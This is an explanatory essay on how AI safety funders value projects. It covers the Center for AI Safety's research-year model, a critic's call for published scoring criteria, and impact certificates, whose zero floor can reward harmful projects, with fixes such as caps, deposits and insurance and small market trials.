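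*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* explains a narrower model, used by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The model measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year's work by an average research scientist on a topic as relevant to safety as making models resist inputs designed to fool them. Work on more relevant topics counts for more, and work on topics of limited relevance counts for nothing.

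In the simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and working for 58 years, and the programme moves them from a topic with a weight of 0 to one with a weight of 1. The benefit is

10 × 0.02 × 58 × (1 − 0) = 11.6 research years,

or 58 per $1 million. The full version adjusts for ability, productivity and people leaving the field, and treats research as 20% less valuable for each year it lies in the future. On that basis, undergraduate research stipends produced 340 research years per $1 million, a student group at a leading university 140, a summer course 19, and the Atlas Fellowship, a $9 million programme for high school students, 4.7.

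If work on making AI more capable also gets a weight of zero, a student who takes such a job counts the same as one who leaves AI altogether. A funder worried about acceleration could use a negative weight instead. Suppose one in five of the researchers in the simple example ends up in a harmful job. The programme's harm would then equal its benefit only if a year in that job did four times as much harm as a year of safety research did good.

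Negative weights can also raise a programme's score. If the students would otherwise have done work with a weight of −0.5, moving them to safety research is worth 17.4 research years, not 11.6. An evaluator therefore has to weight both what participants do and what they would have done otherwise.

A funder can also use the scores to work out how much unseen harm would change a decision. Stipends score 200 research years per $1 million higher than the student group, so the order reverses only if they do at least that much more harm. The Center calls its assumptions first-pass guesses and says it made most of them after "a short moment of thought". In related work on events for professionals, it credits a $5,200 conference social with 150 research years, which makes the social about 85 times as cost-effective as the stipends. That result is a reason to be wary of the method, even before considering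 harm.

### Written scoring criteria

In 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group that had run out of money, argued that AI safety funders relied on informal judgement and had no proper written criteria. All five of the main institutional funders had turned his group down. He had previously spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants earned points according to a published scoring sheet. For example, a rehousing project could earn up to 8 points for providing as many flats as it had promised, and up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be measured by counting.

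In its rejection letter to his group, Open Philanthropy gave no scores and expressed doubts about the group's "political aptitudes" without explaining how it had judged them. The funder did publish a list of considerations for AI governance grants, including whether applicants were aware of the risks and could decide which to deal with first, but the letter didn't mention that consideration. He wanted funders to weight each criterion and score applications against it, though they could overrule the total if they wrote down why.

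Funders gave him several answers. One worried that groups would try to raise their scores, for example by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, and said his fund deliberately included people with different principles. Another manager had once suggested measuring projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but had since decided that calculating this correctly was very difficult and that funders mostly had to make qualitative guesses. The five funders also saw a draft of the criticism, and some corrected facts in it, but the critic thought his main point still held.

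Funders may have more in writing than they publish. In a separate discussion about training grantmakers, one participant said that funders would happily show internal documents to a trainee but kept them off the internet for fear of hostile journalists. Such documents would help a funder's staff reason consistently, but they don't help applicants or outside critics.

The complaint about secrecy is reasonable, but the proposed remedy could increase the bias towards visible benefits. His suggested measures include meetings, papers, videos and laws per dollar. An evaluator can see all of these, and several would have suited a lobbying group. Homelessness funders can count flats because a flat is close to what they want, but in AI safety, as he acknowledged, the countable things are further from the goal.

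It would be better to record the probability and size of possible harm separately from a project's points than to add a line for risk to the score sheet. If a sheet gives up to 90 points for benefits and 10 for avoiding harm, a dangerous project that scores 85 and 0 beats a safe one that scores 70 and 10, even if the danger is a catastrophe. Scoring in micro-dooms would also work, because a project that made catastrophe more likely could get a negative score in proportion to the added risk.

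He also argued that funders who can't estimate a project's effect even to the nearest factor of ten shouldn't choose between individual grants, and should instead fund every plausible proposal in the best category, which he thought was political advocacy. A funder that followed this advice would lose the chance to screen out harmful proposals in that category.

### Certificates that can't fall below zero

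A funder might avoid forecasting by paying for projects only after they have worked. *Impact Markets* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how funders could do this with impact certificates, which are like shares in a charitable project. Suppose ending malaria in Senegal would cost $1 million and be worth $5 million to the people there. Investors buy the certificates for $1 million. If the project succeeds, a foundation buys the certificates from them for $5 million. If it fails, the investors lose their money.

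The foundation then has to judge only which projects worked, while investors predict at their own risk which ones will. Suppose that malaria projects cost $1 million each and one in four succeeds. A foundation that can't tell them apart spends $4 million for each success, while an investor who picks winners half the time spends $2 million. If the foundation pays the investor anything between those two amounts for each success, both are better off. Impact Markets, a three-person team building a marketplace for certificates, hoped that this would attract investors who knew of projects the usual funders would never find.

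The main objection appears in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (Ofer and Cotton-Barratt, 2022). Take an invented project with equal chances of doing 100 units of good and 200 units of harm. Its expected value is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−200) = −50.

If it goes well, a foundation pays 100 for the certificate. If it goes badly, the certificate is worthless, but its owner doesn't have to pay for the damage. To an investor it is therefore worth

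0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

An investor who pays 30 for the certificate expects to make 20, even if everyone agrees that the project is harmful. A certificate for the grant described earlier, which had a 70% chance of doing 10 units of good, would be worth 7 whether the possible loss was 200 units or 2 million.

Other investors can't correct the price by betting against the project. If a certificate has a 10% chance of ending up worth $1 million, it is worth $100,000 today, however terrible the outcomes in the other 90% of cases might be. Anyone who bets on a lower price will lose money on average.

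The price of a certificate also depends on the most enthusiastic buyer, as in the unilateralist's curse. One critic gave OpenAI as an example. If investors saw a 10% chance that some future funder would pay $1 billion for certificates in its creation, those certificates could be worth $100 million, even if everyone today believed that founding OpenAI had been a mistake. Ordinary funding also needs only one willing donor, but that donor has to think the project is good, while an investor in certificates only has to think that somebody may later approve of it.

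Defenders of certificates replied that company shareholders have the same protection. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, and society accepts this because it encourages new businesses. Critics answered that a business usually grows if it does good and stops if it doesn't, and that people it injures can sue. On this view, certificates are more worrying for projects whose effects are permanent and take years to judge, so a market for bed nets would be much safer than one for AI research.

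The Impact Markets team pointed out that prizes have long rewarded successes without penalizing failures, and don't routinely cause catastrophes. Anyone with money and an online following can already reward whatever they like. The team also thought that few investors would put much money into a project just because an unknown funder might later approve of it. This is plausible for a small market, but a critic asked why it would still hold if funders spent billions of dollars on certificates.

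The people who set up such a market have the same incentive. If it succeeds, they may be able to sell certificates for having created it, and if it does great damage, they owe nothing. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt therefore wanted donors to fund this work only in advance.

### Caps, deposits and insurance

Under the first proposed fix, funders would pay no more than a project's ex ante expected value, which is its expected value given the information available before it started. The hypothetical project's ex ante expected value was −50, so funders would pay nothing for its certificate even if the project succeeded.

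Applied literally, the cap also discourages good projects. A project that costs 30 and has equal chances of doing 100 units of good or none is worth 50 beforehand, so a funder would pay at most 50 after a success. Since success is 50% likely, the certificate is worth 25 to an investor, who won't pay 30 for it. A funder could avoid this by paying in full for the result whenever the expected value was positive. But payment would then depend on whether that value was above or below zero, and for a project with a small chance of disaster, determining this may require distinguishing a 3% chance from a 5% chance.

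Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubted that funders would apply a cap reliably. People who have watched a risky project succeed tend to think it was never very risky. Funders may also prefer a simpler rule, such as buying whatever impact they like, and those who apply the cap can't bring the price down much if others ignore it. If each of ten future funders has an independent 5% chance of ignoring the cap, the chance that at least one does is 40%, and the harmful project's certificate is still worth about 20.

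Asking funders for this judgement also has a drawback, since certificates were supposed to spare them from predicting. *Impact Markets* accepts that this weakens the case for certificates, but suggests that noticing possible bad effects may be somewhat easier than working out whether a project will succeed.

A commenter proposed making participants put down a deposit, which funders could destroy if the project turned out net-negative. For the project with equal chances of +100 and −200, a deposit of 100 would reduce the investor's expected return to

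50 − 0.5 × 100 = 0,

and a deposit of 200 would reduce it to the project's true value of −50. But those figures assume that somebody notices the harm. If funders recognise only one such disaster in five, the deposit has to be 500 just to remove the incentive. Few investors could put down that much, and those running good but risky projects would be deterred as well.

Someone else objected that investors would move to a rival market that asked for no deposit. The objector accepted the reply that certificates are worth nothing unless altruistic funders eventually buy them, and that those funders could boycott the rival. The boycott works only if nearly all the funders care about rare disasters.

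With insurance, the seller of a certificate would buy a policy that paid the full cost of any harm, as judged afterwards by a trusted board. Insurers would then have a reason to estimate the danger in advance. One commenter gave the example of Bob, whose project is equally likely to save one life or kill two people. A fair premium would equal the value of one life, but Bob could expect to earn only half that from the certificate, so he wouldn't start. But he would have to buy the policy at the outset, and few people starting a charitable project are thinking about selling certificates in it.

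Insurance can correct the price only for harms that the board can recognise and the insurer can afford. It might work for a drug with side effects, but if a project brings advanced AI forward by a few days, the board will probably never find out, so an insurer could safely charge almost nothing for that risk. If the disaster is large enough, there may be no insurer left to pay. Another commenter first welcomed the idea of letting a market price these risks, then changed their mind in the same comment, reasoning that investors with extreme views set prices. Those who are wrong eventually go bankrupt, but that doesn't help much when nobody has prior experience of the catastrophe.

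### Small trials

By mid-2022 there had been only a few experiments. The Impact Markets team was running a prize contest for forum posts on a website that it could shut down at any time. After the criticism, the team let the contest finish but cancelled the one planned for July, and offered to form a committee that would include both critics and vet certificates. The team wanted to concentrate on articles, papers and some books because these have a clear author and an end date. It considered new organisations and outreach campaigns a poor fit. By February 2023 Manifund had announced an impact market for small grants on forecasting.

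These were sensible places to start, because a forum post or a forecasting project is unlikely to cause a disaster. For the same reason, such a trial could show whether investors buy certificates and funders honour them, but not whether a market would finance a dangerous AI project.

Organisers could test that part safely with play money. They would invent projects, some with a good chance of success and a small chance of catastrophe, and let players trade certificates in them. A computer would draw the outcomes, and other participants, acting as funders, would decide what to pay after seeing how each project turned out. If the dangerous certificates still sold for high prices when the funders had promised to apply a cap, the repair would have failed even though everyone knew the true probabilities.
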